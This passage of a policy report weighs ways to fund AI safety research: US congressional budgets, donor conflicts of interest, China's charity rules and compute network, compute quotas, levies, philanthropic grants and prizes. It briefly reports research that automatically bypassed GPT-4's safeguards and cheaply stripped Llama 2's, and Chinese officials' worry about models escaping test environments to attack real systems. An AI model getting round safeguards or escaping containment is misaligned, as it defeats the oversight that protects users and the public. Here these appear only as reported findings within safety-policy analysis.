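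The Congress elected in November 2026 will have large Democratic majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted for a safety bill, it would still need votes from four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin therefore suggests putting money for CAISI into a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. This approach seems more promising for research funding than for strict regulation, because the administration has already asked for more money.

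Any increase may come slowly. Congress had passed no regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 when that year began in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). If the outgoing members settle the 2027 budget before they leave, the new Congress's first full budget will be for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027.

Its members have so far shown more interest in oversight and rules than in research grants. Lau and colleagues report plans to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and a rewritten bill that would require more incident reports and audits. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which could give CAISI the organised support it has lacked.

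### What donors and suppliers want

Companies supply much of the computing power in these programmes. Eleven of them pledged $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission on 8 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. Six smaller pledges, including $50 million from Amazon Web Services, make up the rest. The pledges are credits and tools, and the White House did not say how it valued them or over what period the companies would deliver them (The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*).

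A gift of credits can bring a supplier new customers. AWS will apply its credits to contracts that agencies and researchers already hold. Suppose a laboratory receives $3 million of credits over three years and builds all its software around the supplier's cloud. If moving to a cheaper provider would then cost $600,000, the supplier can charge up to that much more than its rivals before the laboratory leaves. The laboratory may still be better off than without the credits, but the government should count the later bills when it values the gift.

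The Energy Department's call for projects also required large teams to include an industrial partner, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Companies make up 46 per cent of the institutions taking part but lead only 7 per cent of the projects, while universities lead 60 per cent. The programme therefore looks more like a promising market for corporate suppliers than one that companies control.

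Safety research creates a sharper conflict of interest, because its results could restrict what a donor sells. Donors want different things, depending on their business:

| Donor | Findings that could help its business | Findings that could hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Freely available models are easy to misuse | Leading models need many months of testing before release |
| Nvidia | The best safety methods need a lot of computing power | Governments can reliably track chips and limit their use |
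| AWS | Agents are safest inside a large, well-managed cloud | Researchers can easily move safety tools between providers |

These are inferences from what the companies sell, and any of the findings might be true. A company can also support honest research for good reasons. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many people at the AI companies hold their views on safety sincerely. But in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel" while cheaper Chinese models threaten their business. He was discussing legislation, which research can influence. A company that pays for 20 studies of the dangers of open models and none of closed ones can mislead legislators even if every study is accurate.

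Donors may also want something unrelated from the same government. Nvidia's chief executive lobbied the Trump administration for months before it agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia made its $1 billion pledge ten months later. Lau and colleagues do not link the pledge to the chip decision, but officials who depend on a company for computing power may find it harder to refuse its next request.

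### Can rules keep donors at a distance?

Defenders of joint funding reply that a programme can accept a company's money without letting the company direct its work. A firewall bars donors from choosing projects or delaying results, an independent board makes the decisions, and having several funders prevents any one of them from threatening to close the programme. The donors' interests may also partly cancel out. OpenAI would gain from restrictions on open models, whereas Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. But both companies would lose from research that led governments to slow the whole industry down, so mixed funding offers less protection for that research.

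Medicine provides evidence that funders can bias research. Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), and found that studies paid for by manufacturers were 27 per cent more likely than other studies to report that a product worked. Standard checks of research quality did not explain the difference. Manufacturers may have compared their products with weak alternatives, or published only the results they liked. Good methods within each study are therefore not enough to prevent bias if the donor decides which studies take place.

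An independent board doesn't by itself stop funders from steering the money. American tobacco companies set up a joint research body in 1954 with an advisory board of scientists, who awarded many respectable grants. But company lawyers chose other projects without going through the board, and the industry used the whole program to suggest that the dangers of smoking were still in doubt.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston is a more encouraging case. Since 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency and motor vehicle makers have each paid about half of its core budget. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute appointed an outside team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team confirmed the main result, even though that result supported tighter pollution rules. The equal split probably helped, because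 neither side could dismiss the institute as controlled by the other. No regulator has a fixed commitment to match AI companies' contributions to safety research.

There is some evidence from AI too. OpenAI and Anthropic both contribute to AISI's Alignment Project, and AISI still looks for weaknesses in their models. According to Transformer, the companies' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found. But taxpayers cover AISI's own budget, so this is better evidence for public funding than for a firewall. Readers also can't tell whether the companies left anything out of their reports.

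A firewall can keep donors out of the board's decisions, but it doesn't stop them from restricting what they give. A company can still shape the programme by offering chips but no salaries, or by paying only for research on the security of agents. The government can offset this by spending its own money on the topics donors avoid, but only partly if its share is small. If companies gave $50 million for agent security and the state gave $10 million for everything else, even a fully independent board would spend most of the money on agent security.

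### A pool in the hands of the state

Keeping companies at a distance gives more power to the government, which has interests of its own. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the American state to take increasing control of frontier AI because the security risks are real and officials will not tolerate them. Leicht worries that this control could sustain itself, since a government with the best AI could use it to monitor chips, watch other developers and stay ahead of them. Leicht proposes dividing authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies.

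A safety pool could contribute to this in two ways. Its computers could run surveillance or weapons research, and its access to companies' models could give officials capabilities that no one else outside the companies has. For example, a safety test might find out how a model could attack a power station, and an intelligence agency could use the answer to attack one. Making the pool more useful for studying dangerous models also makes it more attractive for these purposes.

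How serious the danger is depends mainly on what the pool contains. A programme with 2,280 rented chips would not make any government dominant, but a facility with copies of every leading model might, even if it had few chips of its own. The concern is therefore a weak objection to grants and compute credits, and a much stronger one to a central store of models under one ministry.

Political control over grants can also threaten a programme's purpose. Kovac reports that the US budget office has proposed rules that would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, choose which research proposals to fund. Kratsios defended the change, saying that too few proposals aim for a breakthrough and that NSF would continue to judge proposals on merit. The earlier case for programme managers rests on a similar complaint about cautious committees. But a manager whom a minister can dismiss for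 an unwelcome finding has little reason to fund research on the government's own AI systems.

Without a public pool, though, power stays with the companies that own the largest machines. Obernolte defends the National AI Research Resource by arguing that advanced research might otherwise happen only in private, inside those companies. A pool that lets many outside teams study models spreads power more widely than private ownership does, while one that a single office uses for its own projects moves some of that power from companies to the state.

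### Keeping a programme to its purpose

The programme's founding law should define safety research and reserve a minimum share of the money and chip-hours for it. NSF's rule against funding ordinary performance improvements could supply part of the definition. A requirement that at least 80 per cent of chip-hours go to projects whose main aim is safety would give managers a reason to refuse a minister's favourite project. A new majority could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly. The managers should also publish how much time each kind of project used, so that outsiders can check whether the minimum is being met.

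The money should last beyond the next election. In Britain, a government could pay five years of funding into a separate trust upfront, so that its successor could not save money by cancelling the programme. This would also make a failing programme harder to stop, the danger Cohen and Noll described. Guaranteeing the total budget but no single project would reduce that danger. Outside reviewers could recommend closing projects after two or three years. The savings would go to other safety work, so the managers would lose nothing by admitting that a project had failed.

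A programme also needs supporters who would notice if it stopped. Splitting one large computer across ten regions would please legislators but make it unsuitable for experiments that need many chips working together. Keeping the computer whole and giving grants to teams in many places to use it would win supporters with less harm to the research. Hospitals and banks that use the results would also be useful allies, because they want safer products and don't depend on grants.

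Limits on donations have to depend on how much public money is available to replace them. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. If the government held £5.6 million in reserve, the managers could publish a damaging finding about OpenAI's models without worrying that OpenAI would withdraw and another team would lose its grant. Nvidia's $1 billion is 42 per cent of the companies' pledges to the Genesis Mission, and no government is likely to keep that much in reserve. A safety programme that relied this heavily on one supplier would do better to accept a smaller gift, or to take the chip-hours in advance.

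## Does China's stronger central planning produce more safety research?

The Chinese state directs a far larger share of national investment than the British or American government does. If publicly funded AI safety research is scarce in the West mainly because governments there lack this power, it should be plentiful in China. China has expanded its supply of AI compute very quickly, but it has no known large programme devoted to safety research, and private donors have not made up for the lack of one.

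### Charity under state supervision

In October 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, reported that independent AI safety groups in China have "basically no money". A graduate who worries about AI risk can compete for a few posts or a poorly funded doctoral place, but otherwise has to find another job. According to ChinaTalk, lack of money is a bigger obstacle than ideology, and is largely due to how China regulates charity.

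The Charity Law of 2016 made charities register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. ChinaTalk quotes a clause in Article 4 that puts charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. In May 2023, the *China Philanthropy Law Report* from ICNL, an American group that tracks non-profit law, described amendments to the law as pending. The legislature added the clause that December, so it can't explain why no large safety funder appeared earlier, although charities already needed the state's approval.

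A second 2016 law, on overseas non-governmental organisations, probably matters more. Foreign non-profits must register an office in China or work through an approved partner, and the public-security authorities oversee them. ICNL confirms that the law makes it harder for Chinese groups, especially unregistered ones, to get foreign money. According to Shawn Shieh's research, cited by ChinaTalk, many Chinese non-profits went from raising 80 to 90 per cent of their funds abroad to raising that share at home. An American foundation therefore can't simply send grants to a new safety group in Beijing.

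Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give AI safety between $250 million and $600 million a year. Scaled to the size of Chinese giving, that would be $9 million to $23 million a year. The small size of Chinese philanthropy explains most of the gap in dollars, but it would not explain Chinese donations to AI safety being close to zero.

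Companies give 77 per cent of donations in China, while individuals give 67 per cent in America. A rich enthusiast can fund an odd idea more easily than a company that needs good relations with officials. But about 10 per cent of Chinese donations, or $2 billion, goes to scientific research, so a gift to a university's safety laboratory would not be unusual. The rules restrict independent organisations much more than AI safety research itself.

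### What the state pays for

This leaves the government to lead. ChinaTalk names four state-backed bodies as the largest institutions in the field: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, and the standards committee TC260. None works mainly on safety. The Shanghai laboratory comes closest. It has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in a database of Chinese frontier-safety research kept by Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore. It also develops its own language models.

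China's official counterpart to AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions. Its main job was to represent China abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called the association's creation a pivotal moment for Chinese AI governance. But it began without its own budget or staff, according to ChinaTalk, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged that it was not yet equipped to do significant research or testing of its own.

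Official grant notices broadly support ChinaTalk's account. The National Natural Science Foundation has a major programme on explainable and generalisable AI, which overlaps with interpretability research. But the programme's funding guide, translated by CSET as *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, shows that the programme also supports new types of AI model and applications in biology and materials science. Its directions for 2026 include neural networks with built-in geometric symmetries and a platform on which agents manage data, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026). Much of this work would make AI more capable, whether or not it improves safety.

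The foundation is not short of money in general. CGTN's *China boosts 2026 science funding, focusing on basic research* (2026) reported a significant increase in government funding that year. A separate national programme for "next-generation" AI opened in June 2026, but applicants have to log in to see its research directions (NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026)). Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much the Chinese state spends on safety research. The total could be more than CAISI's $10 million, since several large institutions pay safety staff.

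Chinese safety research is growing nonetheless. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that TC260 has published a 90-page study of the risks of AI agents. Another issue reports that CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. Companies can volunteer their models for CAICT's assessments.

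Some of the new money is private. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has formed an alignment team in its AI research unit and is recruiting ten researchers, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. The unit promised them computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier model teams. OpenAI made a similar promise to its Superalignment team, so the chip-hours ByteDance delivers will be better evidence than the announcement.

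### Selling safety to companies that need a permit

The state has been more effective at creating demand for safety services. A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes the requirements: a safety report of more than 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, and tests with tens of thousands of questions. Online vendors offered to handle the paperwork for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan ($2,000 to $11,000).

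Larger firms sell model testing as well as paperwork. RealAI offers adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and also studies interpretability and loss of control. The developer Zhipu has used NetEase, an internet company, to check its models for dangerous capabilities before release. BotSmart tests models for "ideological alignment" and claims that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024.

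That figure must include much more than help with filing. China had registered 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, including 446 that year, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), which summarises an official report. Even if all 446 had paid the highest price ChinaTalk heard, vendors would have earned only 36 million yuan, or about $5 million.

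Most of the required testing concerns political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found sample questions, marketed as a supplement to one national standard, that check whether a model knows that advocating human rights can threaten state power. A model can pass such tests and still deceive its users or help them make weapons. ChinaTalk notes that regulators have rarely emphasised those dangers, and that poor results from leading Chinese companies on tests for them have brought little response.

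The filing system also affects who gets compute, because many cities and districts offer computing subsidies or vouchers only to companies with registered models, though registration doesn't guarantee support. Local governments therefore already use compute to reward companies that follow safety rules. They could do the same for companies that pass tests for dangerous capabilities.

### A national computing network

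China launched its "East Data, West Computing" plan in February 2022. Most data centres were in the crowded east, while the west had more land and renewable power. The plan set up eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters so that western machines could process eastern data. Electricity for computing centres costs about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, less than half the price around Beijing or Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*.

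The official report put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) at the end of 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had reached 2,592 exaflops, up 146 per cent in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. China by then had 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each.

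Estimates of how much of its capacity China uses vary widely:

| Period | What the figure covers | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Central processors in privately held servers | Less than 5% |
| 2025 | Many data centres | 20–30% |
| June 2026 | Computing facilities nationwide | 71.4% |

The first figure comes from a state research centre, cited in The Star's *Tech war* (2024). The second comes from TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market*, and the third from the industry ministry, cited in Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths*. The three figures don't form a reliable trend, because a customer can rent a server but leave its processor idle most of the time. Use has probably risen, though, since Chinese AI services were processing 140 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day by March 2026, more than 1,000 times as many as in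 early 2024.

None of this compute is known to be reserved for safety research. The national platform monitors 1,129 facilities and can assign jobs to 110,000 petaflops, about 7 per cent of the country's AI capacity at the end of 2025. The official report says this capacity supports the economy, major scientific research and government services. A safety team might get time for scientific research, but would have to compete with every other science.

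Reserving a small share of China's computing resources for safety research would support a lot of work. An A100 chip can perform about 312 trillion calculations a second at the precision commonly used for AI. If the official figures use the same precision, 1 per cent of the platform's capacity equals about 3,500 A100s, while the $50 million programme described earlier could rent only 2,280 chips. China also plans to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in data centres over five years, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 24 Chasa's *КМГ*. A thousandth of that investment would be $59 million a year.

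### How local governments undo the plan

Competition between local governments to attract data centres can defeat a national plan. Suppose the country needs 100,000 chips and planners in Beijing want four centres of 25,000 each. Ten provinces may each build one, because construction brings investment and jobs whether or not customers follow. The country then has 250,000 chips, of which only 40 per cent are in use on average. If the provinces bought from different makers, engineers will also struggle to combine the idle chips. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* identifies the incompatibility of Nvidia's and Huawei's software as an obstacle to selling spare capacity.

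The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* blames this kind of rivalry, together with speculative overbuilding, for leaving many centres idle. Later demand may have made some of the early building look less wasteful. But if the price of computing falls by 24 per cent a year, a chip that sits unused for three years loses more than half its value.

The central government has repeatedly tried to restore order, which suggests that local officials have been hard to control even in a one-party state. In May 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called for coordinated planning, and in October President Xi Jinping warned against disorderly expansion while visiting a computing hub in Inner Mongolia. That month the Party and cabinet also told officials to avoid "swarm-like" rushes into new technology and threatened to hold them accountable for major losses (Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles,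 keep AI risks in check*).

Better connections could make some of the scattered machines useful. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* translates an article in which the network scientist Liu Yunjie reports that, in tests, AI training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98 per cent as efficient as training at one site. Liu was arguing for a network to link such sites, and ordinary traffic may be less predictable than test traffic. Local governments have less reason to compete for safety research, since a laboratory with 30 researchers adds little to a province's growth figures.

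### Low priority, scarce chips or missing funders

Chinese officials worry about AI risks more than they used to. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, traced how the concern spread from elite scientists to a July 2024 Party document that called for systems to oversee AI safety. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a May 2026 government policy lists loss of control among the risks of agents and requires developers to be able to block improper behaviour. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. In September a senior official at the internet regulator warned about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

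So far, though, this concern has mostly produced duties for developers, standards and tests. Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable, and a government that expects standards to contain the danger has less reason to fund open-ended research. According to AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated think tank has accepted that advanced AI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Leaders have also pushed local governments to deploy AI faster since DeepSeek's R1 model succeeded in early 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Low priority therefore plausibly explains the lack of research funding, but not Chinese AI safety policy as a whole.

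A shortage of chips explains less. China has 21 per cent of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent, according to an estimate in Global Times' *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). Foreign restrictions also keep the most advanced chips out of China's reach. These limits make it hard to give safety researchers a frontier-scale training run. But China's AI capacity in September 2026 equalled that of about 8 million A100 chips, and reserving the equivalent of 2,280 for safety research would take less than 0.03 per cent of it.

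Chinese researchers have an advantage in access to models. Leading Chinese developers often publish their models' parameters, so a university team can study a strong model's internals without the company's permission. With chips in public hands and open models to study, the scarcest input is probably salaries for people who want to do safety research full-time.

Independent funders could pay those salaries. They could also back a good idea before officials recognise its value. In the United States, a few people with an unpopular idea can look for one wealthy patron. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* finds that this route is missing in China. A researcher whom the Chinese state rejects has few other places to apply.

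Independent funders mainly reduce the damage when a government overlooks a subject. They don't ensure that the government will spend more itself. The United States has the world's largest safety donors, yet CAISI's budget is small. In China, the low priority given to safety research and the lack of independent funders probably reinforce each other, because officials who see little need for the research also control most of the money for studies that could show it is needed.

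### How much one country can prove

China's experience is good evidence against the claim that a strong planner will fund safety research without being pushed to. It does not show that central planning reduces such research. China also has lower incomes, less access to advanced chips and tighter political controls than the United States, and any of these could affect how much safety research it produces. Without planning, China might have had less compute and no more safety research. We also do not know how much either country's public institutions spend on safety in total.

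China can act quickly once its leaders have chosen a goal. It more than doubled its AI compute in a year and made safety filings compulsory for public chatbots. If its leaders decided that research on loss of control was urgent, they could probably provide chips for it within months, though training researchers would take longer.

Comparing Chinese cities would be a better test of public pooling than comparing China with America. Cities face the same national laws and chip restrictions but design their own subsidies. If Shanghai reserved some of its computing vouchers for safety research and a similar city didn't, comparing what their researchers produced over the next few years would help show the policy's effect.

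## Would another arrangement do the job better?

A national pool needs a government that wants safety research and will keep paying for it. China's record suggests that even a powerful state may not want such research. A government could instead make developers contribute, or reward good results without running a research programme. Philanthropists could fund the work without government involvement, or several countries could build a laboratory together.

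### A required share of compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a law requiring American frontier developers to spend at least 25 per cent of their compute on safety research, or donate it to safety non-profits. A developer with a million chips would have to set aside 250,000, about 110 times as many as the $50 million programme could rent. The company would bear the cost and, unless it donated the chips, its own staff would choose the experiments. Those staff already have access to the frontier models and know how they fail, so they would avoid the access problem that limits a public cluster.

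A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the reserved chips, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used those chips to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors working inside the company would then mainly have to check that it had published the work, which is much easier than judging what the work was for.

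Publication also deals with free-riding, since every developer pays and can use the results. But it could make the research less relevant, because staff might avoid testing their newest production code if they would have to release it. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting at about 5 per cent and raising the share once the rules work. At 5 per cent, little would go wrong even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

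The larger weakness is that a quota doesn't ensure good research. A company could meet it by running the same experiment thousands of times, and it has little reason to try harder when its rivals will get the results too. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting outside researchers decide how to use part of the share. If a developer had a million chips, even a fifth of the 25 per cent share would give those researchers 50,000.

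The same proposal would require developers to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers, which leaves at most 5 per cent for capability research. That requirement is a policy for slowing AI down, and a government could adopt the safety share without it.

### A third of the research budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) asks large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It notes that only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. It proposes no penalty for companies that ignore the request, and OpenAI's unkept promise of 20 per cent of its compute is a reason to doubt that companies would meet a voluntary target.

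A share of a company's research budget and a share of its compute can cost different amounts. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute for customers, $10 billion on compute for research and $5 billion on research staff. A quarter of its compute costs $5 billion, and so does a third of its research budget. If it then doubles the compute that serves customers, the compute share rises to $7.5 billion and the budget share stays at $5 billion. The budget rule also lets the company count the people it hires toward its share, which the compute rule doesn't. However, an engineer's time leaves fewer records than a chip's, so salaries are easier to count twice.

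### Relabelled work

Either rule rewards companies for relabelling ordinary work as safety research. Suppose a developer that devotes 5 per cent of its compute to safety has to reach 25 per cent. If it already uses 12 per cent to train its assistant to follow instructions more reliably, it can count that as safety and add only 8 percentage points of new work. The topics listed in Bengio and colleagues' appeal would make this easy, since they include robustness and the reduction of bias, which companies already work on to please customers. To prevent it, a law would need something closer to the National Science Foundation's rule against funding ordinary improvements in performance.

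Companies could also shrink the total the regulator uses to calculate their share. They might move capability research to a subsidiary, or train a model on another model's outputs and leave out the cost of producing those outputs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the technical costs and compute that go into a finished system, partly to close the second loophole.

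The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and how it is split between training models and running them, among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. Such checks would help enforce the 70 per cent minimum for customers, but they would not distinguish safety research from capability research, because a training run uses the same chips and about the same amount of electricity whatever its purpose.

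Auditors therefore have to examine some of the jobs themselves. If a company has mislabelled 5 per cent of its safety jobs, a random sample of 100 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled job. If auditors recognise only half of the mislabelled jobs they see, they still have a 92 per cent chance of catching the company. If the company has mislabelled only 1 per cent of its jobs and auditors recognise every case, the chance is 63 per cent. Random audits can prevent large-scale cheating fairly cheaply, provided that the penalty exceeds what the company saves by cheating.

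### A levy on AI spending

A levy would collect money instead of chips. A 1 per cent levy on the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 would raise $7.25 billion, about 90 times AISI's planned annual budget. That would be enough to rent 331,000 chips for a year at $2.50 an hour each.

Safety research could not absorb that much at once. If each researcher cost $250,000 a year and used another $250,000 of compute, the levy would pay for 14,500 researchers, while AISI has somewhat more than 100 technical staff. A more sensible start would be a levy of 0.1 per cent, which would raise $725 million, enough for 1,450 researchers. The government could also collect more and save the surplus until there were enough researchers to use it.

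Capital spending is a crude basis for the levy. The $725 billion includes some investment unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out SpaceXAI. Developers that rent chips would pay only indirectly, through higher rents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has suggested that AI regulation could apply to companies whose annual spending on AI research or compute exceeds a threshold, and a levy could use the same measure. The levy would have to cover a company's worldwide spending, or the company could avoid it by building its next data centre abroad.

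Making compute more expensive could itself affect safety. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers split their compute between performance and safety, and every 1 per cent rise in performance lowers safety by θ per cent. Safety rises with the compute devoted to it raised to the power α, and performance with its own compute raised to the power β. For identical developers, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if

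θ > α / β

Suppose α and β are both one half, and a developer doubles both kinds of compute. Its performance rises by 41 per cent. If θ is 2, safety falls by 29 per cent, so more expensive compute would increase safety. If θ is a half, safety rises by 19 per cent, so more expensive compute would reduce it. But in either case, a 1 per cent levy that reduced compute by 1 per cent would change safety by at most half a per cent, and how the government uses the money matters much more.

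A levy lets the government pay for salaries, independent teams and topics that companies avoid, but officials have to choose the work well and ask for access to models. Under a compute share, the people who know the models best choose the work, but they are employed by the companies whose products the research might restrict.

### Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution

Philanthropists can act without a law or a budget vote. In July 2026 Resolution, a non-profit founded the month before, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant is more than four times the £27 million (about $36 million) that the international coalition behind the AISI-led Alignment Project had raised.

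Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the base grant is $108 million and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up mathematical research on alignment and to run small and medium-sized experiments, and it plans no large training runs. It will pay well above university and non-profit salaries, though it won't match the shares that frontier developers give their staff.

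Making some of the money conditional is a good way to handle the risk that a new institute can't use all its funding well. If a government gives the institute $160 million at the start, chips may sit idle or hiring may be rushed. Here the funder can hold back about a third of the money until it sees whether the institute can use it.

The grant was also fast, taking six weeks from Resolution and Coefficient's first conversation to confirmation. Canada and Germany took about seven months to go from Canada's letter of intent to their joint announcement for LawZero. Coefficient did not have to persuade two governments or justify its choice to voters. This independence is also the main objection to relying on it, because nobody outside the foundation can overrule its staff if they have a blind spot.

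Resolution began with Coefficient as its sole funder, though it hopes to raise money from others later. An organisation with several donors is more likely to survive if one of them loses interest. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes another safety non-profit, whose backers in 2025 included Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient. Two organisations with different lists of donors may therefore still depend on one foundation's judgement.

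Resolution expects much more private money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. These donors would give most when AI companies were doing well. If a foundation held $10 billion of AI shares and gave away 5 per cent of its assets each year, a 60 per cent fall in the shares would cut its grants from $500 million to $200 million. These donors might also hesitate to fund research that could cause such a fall.

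### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

Philanthropy can pool compute as well as money. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco that has no connection with the government's CAISI, gives safety researchers time on 256 A100 chips and help from its staff. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes access as free. The chips can supply about 2.2 million chip-hours a year, which would cost $5.6 million at $2.50 an hour. Isambard-AI has roughly 20 times as many chips, and they are newer.

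Researchers have done influential work even on this small machine. One team used it to find an automatic way to bypass the safeguards on GPT-4 and other models. Another showed that a few hundred dollars of training could remove most of the safeguards from Meta's openly available Llama 2. Neither experiment needed anything close to a frontier cluster. CAIS chose these examples itself, and some of the teams might have found chips elsewhere, but they are good evidence that modest pooled compute can produce results that developers notice.

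CAIS also has to ration its cluster. According to CAIS's *New Project Approval Form*, staff consider the strength of a proposal and what the team has already produced with the cluster. Jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run, and the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips. These rules suit small experiments and make large ones difficult. By September 2025 CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they already had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. That saves CAIS from reviewing every applicant, but a researcher whom Schmidt Sciences turns down loses the chance of free use of the cluster as well as the grant.

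Philanthropy makes up for a government's neglect of a subject, and it can also make up for slow procurement. It does little about free-riding, because developers can use the published results without paying.

### Rewards, purchases and liability

A government can also pay for results and leave the choice of methods to others. CAIS's *Field Building* describes a small private version called SafeBench, which offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks: five of $20,000 and three of $50,000. Benchmarks are a useful target for prizes because many dangerous failures still lack a good test, and inventing one takes more thought than computing power. Larger prizes have the drawback described earlier, that teams must fund their work before they know whether they will win.

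An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if someone develops it to an agreed standard. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion on these terms for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. For AI, a government might promise $50,000 for each of the first 1,000 hospitals that install a monitor for AI agents, if the monitor passes a public test. If the monitor costs $20 million to develop and $10,000 to install, the developer recovers its costs after 500 hospitals. Unlike with a prize, the government pays only when someone uses the invention. An advance purchase commitment would not work for interpretability research, which may not lead to a product for many years.

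A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. Taxpayers bear that part of the cost, and the company chooses the research. In the earlier example of five developers, a 20 per cent credit would lead a developer to keep funding research until another dollar brought it only 80 cents. Total spending would rise from 4 to 6.25, still far below the planner's 400, which would require a 90 per cent credit. As with matching funds, companies could also claim the credit for other work relabelled as safety research. A safety credit would also have to be more generous than the existing US credits for general research to change what companies study.

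Direct subsidies for compute have similar problems. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) reports that Beijing offers providers of large AI models 100 million yuan (about $15 million) a year for computing, and that Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan and covers up to half of a firm's costs. In its model, such subsidies can benefit consumers by more than they cost if the companies' own costs are low enough, but this calculation leaves out safety. Subsidised chips may do harm if the recipient uses them to race. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a subsidy to a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rival often makes a disaster more likely. A very large subsidy to one developer has the opposite effect, because it puts that developer far enough ahead to be careful.

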